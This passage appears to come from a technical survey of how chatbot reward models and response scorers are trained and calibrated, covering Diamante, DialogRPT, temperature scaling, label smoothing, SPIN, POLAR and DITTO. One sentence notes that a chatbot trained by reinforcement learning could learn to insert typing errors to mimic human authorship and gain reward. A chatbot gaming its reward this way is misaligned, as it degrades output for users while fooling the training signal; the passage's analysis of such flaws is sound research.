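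Appropriate refusals also fared badly, because users seldom reward a chatbot for declining a request. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples from the training data with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. The safety score still fell somewhat in both trained versions.

The goodbyes show how a scorer can learn to credit a word in the response for an effect of the context. People gave hearts at the end of pleasant conversations, where a goodbye is normal. The scorer's input included the earlier turns, so with enough data it could have learned that a goodbye in the middle of a conversation gets no hearts. But an ordinary chatbot rarely says goodbye at the wrong moment, so the logs probably contained few examples.

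Comparing responses to the same message would have helped, because most suitable responses to a farewell also contain a farewell. Diamante's random responses might help too, because some would be farewells from other conversations, and the loss would rank them last wherever they did not belong. Han and colleagues instead propose, for future work, rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

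## The scale of the scores and what they say about probability

Reranking uses only the order of the responses, so it works equally well whether or not the scores correspond to real probabilities. The scores' actual values matter if a developer wants to reject responses below a threshold, combine the score with another, or use it as a reward in reinforcement learning, but the three-term loss leaves much about those values undetermined.

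### No common zero across conversations

Adding the same constant to every score in a conversation doesn't change the loss, so a single threshold for all conversations can fail badly. Suppose that in a conversation about a job interview, one scorer gives excellent advice −3 and poor advice −5. A second scorer gives them 3 and 1 and has the same loss. A threshold of 0 would reject the excellent advice under the first scorer and accept the poor advice under the second.

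The constants are unlikely to be completely arbitrary, because the same parameters score every context and similar conversations probably get similar constants. But the loss does not train the network to make them comparable.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well scores can be compared across contexts. They used a language model to label 948 responses from real chatbot conversations by whether the user's next message showed satisfaction. They measured the AUC over all the responses together, so a good response in one conversation had to score above a bad response in another. Several well-known preference models trained on pairs did clearly worse than the researchers' own scorer, which was trained on single responses labelled with four levels of user satisfaction. Some of that lead may arise because the test's conversations and labels came from the same sources as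 the scorer's training data.

*Poolwise* (2026) also examines selection across prompts. Among other things, it measures the difference in average score between longer and shorter prompts for 17 released scorers. One cannot tell from the scores alone whether such a difference arises because responses to one group are better or because of the free constants.

### DialogRPT's single-score probabilities

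Such constants don't affect DialogRPT's loss either, but Gao and colleagues apply the sigmoid to each response's own score and treat the result as a probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(s)$ is the probability of beating a response that scores 0. The loss does not determine which response scores 0, so $\sigma(s)$ has no fixed meaning.

In one example, a Reddit user writes "I love NLP!", meaning natural language processing. The scorer trained on direct-reply counts gives 0.033 to "Me too!" and 0.644 to "Can you tell me how it works?" Neither number is the probability of an identifiable event. Undoing the sigmoid gives raw scores of −3.4 and 0.6, and applying the sigmoid to the difference between them gives the scorer's predicted probability, 98%, that the question will get more direct replies than "Me too!"

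The combined score that Gao and colleagues use for reranking multiplies such values:

$$\sigma(h_0)\,\big[w_1\,\sigma(h_1) + w_2\,\sigma(h_2) + w_3\,\sigma(h_3)\big],$$

where $h_0$ is the raw score for resembling a human response, and $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the raw scores for direct replies, longer discussion and upvotes. They fitted the weights to the five judges' choices in the 1,000 machine-generated pairs described earlier. The judges had picked the response they would prefer to send or receive. The fitted weights were −0.50 for direct replies, 0.48 for longer discussion and 1.0 for upvotes. Gao and colleagues interpret the negative weight as a preference for responses that do not address too broad an audience.

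Fitting the weights corrected the relative importance of the three kinds of feedback. Multiplying the human-likeness value by just one kind of feedback gave a result that agreed with the judges 74.9% to 76.2% of the time. The fitted combination reached 79.2% in cross-validation, which tests the weights on pairs not used to fit them.

The weights cannot correct for a constant added inside a sigmoid, and such a constant can change which response scores higher, even within one context. For example, one response might have raw scores of 2 for human-likeness and 0 for feedback, while another has 0 and 1.5. The table shows their products after adding a constant to both human-likeness scores, using only one kind of feedback with a weight of 1.

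| Constant added | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

All three versions have the same training loss, but the last one returns a different response. Adding weighted raw scores instead of multiplying sigmoids would avoid this, because a constant would then change the score of every response in the context by the same amount. The 79.2% suggests that DialogRPT's constants happened to be usable on these data, although the loss did not ensure this.

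### Why the scores can keep growing

The loss also leaves the scale of the scores open, because the labels give the same order in every quadruple. If a scorer already has every training quadruple in that order, enlarging all its scores widens every margin and lowers the loss:

| Scores (human, model, random) | Loss | Predicted chance that human beats model |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.5, −1 | 0.201 | 62% |
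| 4, 3, −2 | 0.107 | 73% |
| 8, 6, −4 | 0.042 | 88% |
| 20, 15, −10 | 0.002 | 99% |

The order is the same in every row, and so is the evidence about people's preferences. No finite set of scores minimises the loss.

Mistakes on the training data limit how large the scores grow. Suppose the two scores in every pair differ by 1, and the scorer orders 80% of the pairs correctly. The loss is then lowest when all the scores are multiplied by 1.39, which makes the predicted probability 80%, equal to the accuracy. A network that memorises its training pairs makes no mistakes on them, so the loss pushes its confidence towards 100%, even if it would order only 70% of new pairs correctly.

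With unlimited data, the same text would sometimes come from different sources, and the log-ratio result would give finite margins. In a real dataset, most responses longer than a few words appear only once, so a large network could separate them by source. Diamante's short training, low learning rate and freshly drawn responses probably limit how large its scores grow, but they don't tie the scale to how often people agree.

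### A probability about the source

Even if a scorer has the ideal scale, its probabilities can mislead someone who reads them as predictions of what people prefer. With only human and model responses in the loss, the best score was 3.0 for the joke about saving the fur and −2.3 for the dull remark. The sigmoid of their margin, 5.3, is 99.5%. This is the probability that the annotator wrote the joke, given that one of the two responses came from an annotator and the other from the model. The share of people who would prefer the joke might be only 70%.

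The two probabilities are equal in the special case described earlier, where annotators select a candidate without editing it and choose in proportion to worth. Otherwise, the scorer's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated for where responses come from but badly overconfident as predictions of what people like.

### Measuring calibration

A scorer is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. For example, when it gives responses a 70% chance of being preferred, people should choose them 70% of the time. To check this, a researcher can have people compare pairs of responses that the scorer has not seen, then group the pairs by the predicted probability for the higher-scoring response. The researcher then compares each group's average prediction with how often people chose that response.

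| Predicted probability | Pairs | Average prediction | Favourite won | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 60–70% | 150 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 80–90% | 250 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 90–100% | 300 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

Plotting the fourth column against the third gives a reliability curve. A calibrated scorer's curve lies on the diagonal, and this one lies below it, which shows overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the curve as the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs:

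$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average prediction}_b - \text{observed frequency}_b\big|.$$

Here it is $0.1(0.03) + 0.15(0.07) + 0.2(0.11) + 0.25(0.15) + 0.3(0.14) = 0.115$, or 11.5 percentage points.

If a researcher checks calibration using only the probability that the labelled winner wins, the outcome is always "yes", and a scorer that always predicts 100% looks best calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain preference models are, avoids this problem by entering every pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always lists the preferred item second, so its reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range.

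A scorer can have a low ECE without being useful. As *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out, a predictor that always returns the average outcome has an ECE of zero. When each pair is entered in both orders, that average is 50%, which is what a scorer predicts if it gives every response the same score. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), also penalizes uninformative predictions. It is 0.25 for a scorer that always predicts 50% and about 0.22 for the scorer in the table, so the scorer in the table carries some information despite its overconfidence.

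### How well calibrated preference models are

In 2021, Askell and colleagues found that all but the smallest of their preference models trained to compare summaries were very well calibrated on test summaries from the same source. People had labelled both the training and test data by comparing two texts, so this result does not extend to labels based on where a response came from.

More recent tests use data from outside the training source, with mixed results. *RewardUQ* trained models on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs, and tested them on RewardBench. The ECE was generally below 0.1, but the researchers had already discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on UltraFeedback, so a developer who ignores calibration might get a higher ECE. In the detailed comparison, the smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when their predictions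 were further from 50%. The researchers attribute the diminishing benefits of larger models to greater overconfidence.

Peng and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.8% for their scorer and 8.8% for ArmoRM, an established preference model, on a benchmark called RM-Bench. They fitted a conversion from score margins to probabilities on half of the benchmark and measured the error on the other half, so these figures show the error that remained after correction. Keeping only the half of the pairs with the largest margins raised accuracy from just under 80% to 87%, so larger margins did indicate more reliable rankings.

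*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measures calibration on three levels of quality (bad, normal and good) instead of on pairs. The baseline language model had an expected calibration error of 26.7% on RewardBench, and two trained versions had 10.6% and 5.2%. Accuracy rose from 69.6% for the baseline to 81.0% and 90.9% for the trained versions.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) also found that the best-calibrated Bradley-Terry scorers tended to be accurate, though the correlation was imperfect. It tested the scorers on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and turned the four scores into a probability that each response is the correct one. The correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The paper's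 formula divides each reward by the sum of the four, which is right for worths but not for raw scores. If the paper did not exponentiate the scores first, its probabilities would depend on the scores' arbitrary zero point.

Giving each response a single number can itself harm calibration. In the same paper, classifiers trained separately on each pair of items were well calibrated on people's rankings of films and political parties. Converting their probabilities into one worth per item made calibration poor. The earlier example with responses A, B and C has the same problem, since no set of scores could match all three odds.

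Each item in these benchmarks has one label that counts as correct. A calibrated 80% therefore means the scorer is right on 80% of the items to which it assigns that probability. To learn whether 80% of people prefer a response, a researcher needs several people's judgements of the same pair.

### Rescaling with a temperature

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is to divide every margin by a number $T$, called the temperature:

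$$P(r_1 \text{ preferred to } r_2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(c, r_1) - s(c, r_2)}{T}\right).$$

The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out human judgements. In the invented table, $T = 2$ changes the average predictions to 0.53, 0.58, 0.63, 0.70 and 0.83. These almost match the observed frequencies, and the ECE falls from 0.115 to below 0.01. The order of the responses does not change, so the accuracy stays the same.

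Peng and colleagues use a slightly more general version, $\sigma(ad + b)$, where $d$ is the margin and both $a$ and $b$ are fitted. For a comparison between two responses, $b$ should be zero, because swapping them must change the probability from $p$ to $1 - p$.

When fitting a temperature, the choice of judgements matters more than the fitting method. A temperature fitted to Diamante's own labels would calibrate the scorer's predictions of which source a response came from. To predict which of the 20 candidates people would prefer, the developer would need people to compare pairs of model responses, as Gao and colleagues' judges did. Their 1,000 pairs would probably be plenty, since the temperature is a single number.

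A single temperature cannot correct a scorer that is overconfident about random responses but underconfident about model ones, and it does not shift the zero point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for uses such as safety filters, which need a probability for a single response. With responses labelled good or bad, a developer could fit $\sigma(as + b)$, where $s$ is the score of one response. But the same $a$ and $b$ would apply to every conversation, so score offsets that vary between conversations would still cause errors.

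### Softer labels

Label smoothing changes the training instead. It treats each label as correct with probability $1 - \epsilon$, so that a pair with margin $d$ contributes

$$-(1 - \epsilon)\log \sigma(d) - \epsilon \log \sigma(-d).$$

The label-smoothed loss for a single pair is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 1 - \epsilon$, where $d$ is the margin between the two scores. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the best margin is 2.2, and a larger margin raises the loss. The three margins in a quadruple cannot all be 2.2, because the human-random margin is the sum of the human-model and model-random margins. The total loss is lowest when those two margins are each 1.63, a probability of 84%, and the human-random margin is 3.27, a probability of 96%.

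Smoothing therefore stops the scores from growing without limit, but $\epsilon$ is a guess about how often labels are wrong. Using a single value also implies that the label is as likely to be wrong when it ranks the joke above the dull remark as when it ranks the joke above the complaint about trains. A larger $\epsilon$ for human-model pairs would be more realistic. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance of a random answer. This limits the loss from a wrong label, but larger margins in the labelled direction still lower the loss, so the scores can keep growing.

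Graded labels let the developer set the target from data instead of guessing it. If seven of ten people prefer the joke, the target is 0.7 instead of $1 - \epsilon$, and the best margin is $\log(7/3) = 0.85$. The sigmoid of the margin then estimates the share of people who prefer the joke, which is how a reader would naturally interpret it. The weighted loss in HelpSteer2-Preference makes strong preferences count more, but its target for every pair is still 100%, so the sigmoid of the margin does not estimate this share.

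In a related approach, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language model judges to predict how preferences are distributed, using rewards based on accuracy measures such as the Brier score. The Gemma-2-9B judge trained this way had a Brier score of 0.095, the lowest of the methods tested. Training with a logarithmic reward was less successful, perhaps because it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that training becomes unstable.

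Diamante's data do not support graded labels, because one annotator settled on each response. Collecting ten judgements per pair would also require the separate labelling that the method avoids.

### Centring the scores

A developer can remove the free constant by adding a penalty to the loss. *RewardUQ* uses one that it credits to Eisenstein and colleagues:

$$\gamma\,\big(s(c, r^+) + s(c, r^-)\big)^2,$$

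where $\gamma$ is a small weight. Scores of 1.5 and −0.5 have a penalty of 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.01$. Scores of 101.5 and 99.5, which have the same margin, have a penalty of 404. The penalty is zero at 1 and −1.

*RewardUQ* needs the penalty because some of its methods train several scorers and treat differences between their scores as uncertainty. Without it, one scorer might give the joke 1.5 and another 101.5, which would look like enormous uncertainty even if both scorers gave the same margin between every pair of responses.

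Centring does not make a threshold meaningful, however. If all the responses in one conversation are good and all those in another are bad, the penalty pulls both sets towards an average of zero. A positive score then means that a response is better than others seen in similar contexts, but it may still be poor. Centring also does not limit the scale, since scores of 10 and −10 average zero and so have no penalty.

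Quadruples allow another way to set the zero point of the scores, though it is untested. Penalising only $s(c, r_R)^2$ would pull the scores of random responses towards zero in every context. Most random responses are irrelevant whatever the context, so their quality varies less between conversations than that of human or model responses. A score near zero would then suggest an irrelevant response, which is a more useful reference point for a filter.

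### Reinforcement learning and direct comparison

In reinforcement learning, the scale of the scores affects how far the chatbot changes. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original chatbot's probabilities. The chatbot that best balances the score against this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{original}}(r \mid c)\; e^{s(c, r)/\beta}.$$

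Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the joke relative to the dull remark by 7.4 if the margin is 2, and by 55 if it is 4. A constant shared by all responses in a context cancels in this formula, but real training algorithms only approximate the ideal result. They must estimate the expected reward in each context, which is harder when the constant varies between contexts.

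Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, argue that poor calibration across prompts makes training unstable. Their method, developed at ByteDance, does not score responses separately. It gives a language model the prompt and two responses and asks whether one is better than the other. The probability of "yes" is the preference. Because language models often favour a response for its position, the researchers train on both orders and average the two results:

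$$P(r_1 \text{ preferred to } r_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid r_1, r_2) + P(\text{no} \mid r_2, r_1)\big].$$

Two identical responses then get exactly 50%. After training on about 262,000 human comparisons, the model chose the better response in 69.5% of pairs like its training data, compared with 65.8% for a model that scored responses separately. On prompts from outside the training distribution, the figures were 74.4% and 70.9%. The two models were about equally accurate on RewardBench. Xu and colleagues say their approach improves calibration, but they report only accuracy, and a model can order more pairs correctly without giving better probabilities.

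For reinforcement learning, the reward is the probability of beating a fixed reference response to the same prompt. This removes the free constant. It also reduces the incentive to keep raising the score, because the reward levels off near 1 once a response is clearly better than the reference. An ordinary scorer can give the same kind of reward, using $\sigma(s(c, r) - s(c, r_{\text{ref}}))$, but an inflated scale would make the reward level off too early. A 70-billion-parameter chatbot trained with direct comparisons averaged 52.3 on ByteDance's internal tests, compared with 50.9 for standard training.

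The choice of reference brings back part of the zero-point problem, because beating a poor response means less than beating a good one. Xu and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the reference from the original chatbot's responses, using a smaller model:

| Reference response | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
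| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Surprisingly, the worst of five worked better than a single sample. Xu and colleagues explain that the quality of a single sample varies more from prompt to prompt, so the same probability means different things in different contexts. The gap is under one point and they report no error bars, so it could be due to chance. The decline after 30 happened because an ordinary scorer picked the references, and with more candidates it was more likely to pick one it overrated.

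## When the human response is not the better one

The three-term loss always ranks the human response above the model's, but in some quadruples most people would choose the model's response. An annotator who selects the first suitable candidate may leave an equally good one unread, and that one can later become $r_M$. A tired annotator may type "Just brush her" when one of the seven candidates was livelier. In Lu and colleagues' ratings, human responses scored higher on average than PLATO-XL's but lower than the finished chatbot's.

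Ranking human responses above model responses becomes less reliable if a developer reuses the human responses with a better model. Replacing PLATO-XL's candidates with those of a 2026 chatbot would produce many pairs in which a person's hurried sentence from 2022 ranks above a better response. Keeping the old candidates avoids these errors, but the training data then contain no response that ranks above a human one, so the scorer would have to extrapolate to rank a new chatbot's best responses.

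### What wrong labels do to the margin

Suppose every human-model pair contains a better and a worse response, and the scorer can tell which is which. Everyone agrees on the better one, but in a share $\epsilon$ of the pairs the annotator wrote the worse one. The expected loss has the same form as the label-smoothed loss, so the best margin between the better response and the worse one is

$$d = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

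| Wrong labels | Best margin | Predicted chance that the better response wins | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 | 99% | 0.056 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 80% | 0.500 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 70% | 0.611 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 60% | 0.673 |
| 60% | −0.41 | 40% | 0.673 |

The scores rank responses in the right order as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, and reranking depends only on that order. But a wrong label has much more influence than a right one. At a margin of 2.20, the pair's error is 0.9 if the label is wrong and 0.1 if it is right, so one wrong label changes the scores as much as nine right ones.

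Wrong labels do more harm when they cluster. Suppose a fifth of conversations are factual questions, where the model is often more accurate than the annotators and 70% of the labels are wrong. In the other conversations, 7.5% are wrong. Only 20% of all labels are then wrong, but the best margin for a scorer that can identify factual questions is −0.85 on those questions and 2.51 elsewhere. The scorer would therefore consistently prefer the worse response to a factual question.

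### Learning who wrote the response

A scorer can also order the training pairs correctly for the wrong reason. Because the log-ratio compares human with model probability, anything more common in human text than in the model's raises the best score. If 5% of human responses contain a typo, only 0.1% of the model's do, and nothing else distinguishes them, a typo raises the best score by about 4, which is more than the 3.0 that the joke about saving the fur scored.

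Typing errors would rarely affect reranking, because hardly any of the 20 candidates would contain one. Length and stock phrases are a bigger problem because they vary among candidates. If annotators write more briefly than the model, the scorer may give the highest score to the shortest candidate even when it is dull. In reinforcement learning, rare signs of human authorship matter too, because the chatbot could learn to produce them, for example by making typing errors.

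Askell and colleagues trained a network to tell human text from model text. They left a third of the training texts as humans had written them, cut another third short for a 13-billion-parameter language model to continue, and had the same model write the rest. The network seemed able to identify poor model text, but using it to choose completions worked less well than using the language model's own probabilities. Larger networks were more accurate overall but less accurate just after a text switched from human to model writing.

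More recent work shows the same gap between recognising a response's source and choosing a good response. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish demonstrations from a model's own responses. Their method, PARED, uses only eight properties of a response, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, some for adults and some for children, and GPT-OSS-20B wrote the other responses.

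The classifiers had an AUC of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. But when they were used to pick the best of 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B, an AI judge preferred the pick to a randomly chosen alternative in only 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much.

Tests of writing quality can hide this problem. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), the AI detector Pangram scored 65.0% on a benchmark of writing quality, the highest of any model not trained for the task. It was almost perfect on datasets where the AI text was the worse one in each pair, but close to chance on pairs that did not involve telling AI text from human text. A model trained to judge writing scored 74.3%.

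### Whose writing people prefer

Findings differ on whether people prefer human or AI text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), annotators in several languages chose between a human text and two machine-generated ones, or rejected all three. They generally preferred the human text when they could clearly identify it, and otherwise tended to prefer machine text. A Russian annotator who recognised the source of every news text preferred the human ones, while two less accurate annotators preferred the machine-generated ones. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards text by other people. But three of four annotators preferred the machine's responses to emotional questions, where the researchers had expected annotators to favour human empathy.

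A later experiment found that people can recognise the human response and still prefer the AI's. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had 100 annotators compare AI responses with human ones from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora and the forum Reddit. The annotators judged the AI response less human-like in 93.3% of 134 comparisons, but preferred it in 60.4% (95% interval 52% to 68%). When the AI responses were rewritten to remove laboured explanations, the preference rose to 67.4%, although the difference could be due to chance.

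The annotators answered both questions on the same screen, so one judgement may have influenced the other. Some of the human responses were probably weak, because the researchers deliberately sampled unpopular responses as well as popular ones.

Single responses to public questions also differ from conversations. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people held live conversations, averaging about 12 exchanges, with either an AI or a human. As the title states, the AI's support was better only when people had chosen it. A label based only on who wrote the response cannot capture this difference.

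People's preference for longer responses can also conflict with the assumed order. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined people's ratings of AI responses, adjusting for the prompt, the model and the response's position. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 for relevance and 1.58 for coherence. Longer responses may contain more useful material. But if annotators write briefly to save time, Diamante's scorer will learn to penalise length, which readers often like.

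Replacing the annotators with an AI judge can introduce the opposite bias. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* reports that language models were particularly bad at judging pairs of human and AI text, in line with earlier findings that they tend to prefer the AI's. Language models are also poor at predicting which human responses people like. When Zhang and colleagues had four models rank real responses to the same question, the models put the most popular one first only 8% to 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Popularity is an imperfect measure of quality, but these judges are not a neutral substitute for readers.

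Ranking human responses above model responses was a reasonable approximation for PLATO-XL. With a current chatbot, a developer should have people compare a sample of the pairs before training on that ranking.

### Self-play and its fading signal

Later methods kept the idea of ranking responses by source but used it to train the chatbot directly. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which ranks the responses in a dataset above those from the chatbot's previous version. SPIN has no separate scorer. A response's score is the amount by which training has raised its log-probability:

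$$s(c, r) = \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(r \mid c)}{p_t(r \mid c)},$$

where $p_t$ is the previous version, $p_\theta$ is the version in training and $\lambda$ sets the scale. The pairwise logistic loss then makes the dataset's response more likely relative to the chatbot's own. The new version generates the responses for the next round. The same loss appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for training a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate scorer.

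With two sources, the best score for a response is the log-ratio of its probability in the dataset to its probability under the previous version of the chatbot. If $\lambda = 1$, SPIN's score equals that log-ratio when $p_\theta$ matches the dataset exactly. Once the chatbot matches the dataset, any two responses are equally likely to appear in either order, so the best margin is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that training stops at this point.

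In the SPIN experiments, the gains shrank as expected. A 7-billion-parameter chatbot's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with 2.66 points from the first round, 1.32 from the second and less from each later one. The responses used as the human ones came from UltraChat, a dataset that OpenAI's models generated. The experiments therefore show a chatbot learning from a stronger model and provide no evidence that human text is better.

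T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), adds a third response. It ranks the dataset's response above the current chatbot's, and the current chatbot's above one from the initial version. The second comparison can still guide training when the first has become uninformative, provided the chatbot has improved. The design resembles Diamante's, with the initial version's response in place of the random one, but T-SPIN compares only adjacent responses in the ranking.

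T-SPIN also uses the log-probability as the score, which removes a mismatch in SPIN between a response's score and its probability. Under SPIN with $\lambda = 1$, a response whose probability rises from 0.1% to 1% scores 2.3, while one that rises from 20% to 30% scores 0.4, although the chatbot is far more likely to produce the second. With a quarter of the annotated examples, T-SPIN matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning that used all of them.

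PARED keeps its comparison useful by retraining the classifier as the chatbot changes. Wiliński and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot on 4,000 demonstrations in several ways, and an AI judge compared each version with the original:

| Training | Win rate against the original, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 79.0% |
| DPO on demonstrations over saved model responses | 46.9% |
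| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

Ranking demonstrations above a fixed set of model responses helped the fine-tuned chatbot but not the original. Ranking responses by source may therefore work better as a refinement after fine-tuning than as the first training step.

### Ranking by the strength of the model

Another approach leaves human responses out of the ranking. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALMoST, a method that assumes larger models, and models with more or better example conversations in their prompts, write better responses. The researchers used LLaMA models with 7 to 30 billion parameters to generate five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. They ranked the five according to these assumptions and trained a scorer on pairs with the pairwise logistic loss.

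Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed order is "often wrong" and that the errors destabilised training. They therefore removed responses with phrases such as "I don't know", along with pairs whose supposedly better response was suspiciously short. They also kept only the pairs for which a second scorer agreed with the assumed order. That scorer was trained on 20,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, so the filtering still relied on human preferences. Only 13,000 pairs remained, which means the researchers discarded 87% if they began with all ten pairs for each prompt.

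Human judges preferred a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained with the resulting scorer to two models that relied on costlier data. They chose it over Alpaca, which learned from the outputs of InstructGPT, in 55% of comparisons, and over Dolly-v2, which learned from human-written examples, in about 59%.

Even the better response in a pair may not need to be very good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses that are both worse than its own. In one test, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs that differed in their number of bold sections made it write more sections, even when both responses in a pair had fewer than its own responses.

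*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends this to reasoning. Training a model to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's responses over those of a 3-billion-parameter model improved its reasoning about as much as training on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 that an automatic checker had sorted by correctness. Reasoning improves fairly predictably with model size, so the assumption that the larger model's response is better is probably more reliable there than for humour or sympathy.

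### Learning authorship first and preferences second

POLAR makes recognising authorship a deliberate first stage of training. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, designed it to score a candidate response by comparing it with a reference response to the same prompt. For each pretraining example, one language model writes $r_1$ and $r_2$, and a different one writes $r_3$. The loss is

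$$-\log\sigma\big(s(c, r_1, r_2) - s(c, r_1, r_3)\big),$$

so a candidate scores higher if the model that wrote the reference also wrote the candidate. This stage does not assume that either model is better.

In the second stage, people rank three responses from one model. The best becomes the reference, and the scorer learns to rank the second above the third. Because all three come from the same model, the scorer cannot get the order right by identifying which model or person wrote each response.

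POLAR's 7-billion-parameter scorer predicted people's preferences in creative writing with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for the best existing scorer. Training InternLM3-8B with this scorer as the reward raised the chatbot's average on 20 benchmarks from 56.5 to 63.2. Without the authorship stage, the average reached 60.8, so that stage accounted for about 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained. However, POLAR needs a good reference response, which a chatbot does not have when a user sends a new message.

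### Comparing responses directly

For many recent scorers, people or language models compare chatbot responses directly, so no order is assumed in advance. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a language model reads the conversation and two chatbot responses, writes a short critique and picks one. A judging prompt in *Omni-Reward* (2025) also allows a tie, though the judge should avoid one where possible. These comparisons can still favor one chatbot's style over another's, but the label no longer depends on whether a person wrote the response.

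Diamante's annotators also made comparisons of this kind whenever they selected or revised one of the seven candidates. If the interface recorded which candidate they started from, a developer could train on model-over-model pairs from roughly 46,000 contexts without new annotation. These pairs would also resemble the scorer's task in use, which is to choose among 20 candidates.

### Imitating one person

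The human-over-model order remains reasonable when the goal is to write like a particular person, because signs of authorship are then exactly what the chatbot should learn. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, developed DITTO for this purpose. It starts from fewer than ten examples of someone's writing and fine-tunes a model on them briefly. It then repeatedly generates new responses and trains with DPO on three kinds of pairs:

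| Better response | Worse response | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The person's writing | Current model | 70% |
| The person's writing | Earlier version of the model | 20% |
| Later version of the model | Earlier version of the model | 10% |

GPT-4 judged which of two texts sounded more like a given author, for 20 authors of emails, blog posts and news articles. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods on average. In a separate study, 16 people each supplied a few emails and then chose between the methods' drafts without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning won 55.5%, and GPT-4 with the participants' own prompts won 46.9%.

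DITTO benefited more from fresh model responses than from ranking the model's versions against each other. In tests on the emails and blog posts, its win rate was 70.1%. The rate fell to 68.1% without comparisons between model versions, and to 57.3% when Shaikh and colleagues generated all the model responses at the start. Diamante resembles this last version because it redraws $r_M$ in every epoch, but always from the original seven candidates.
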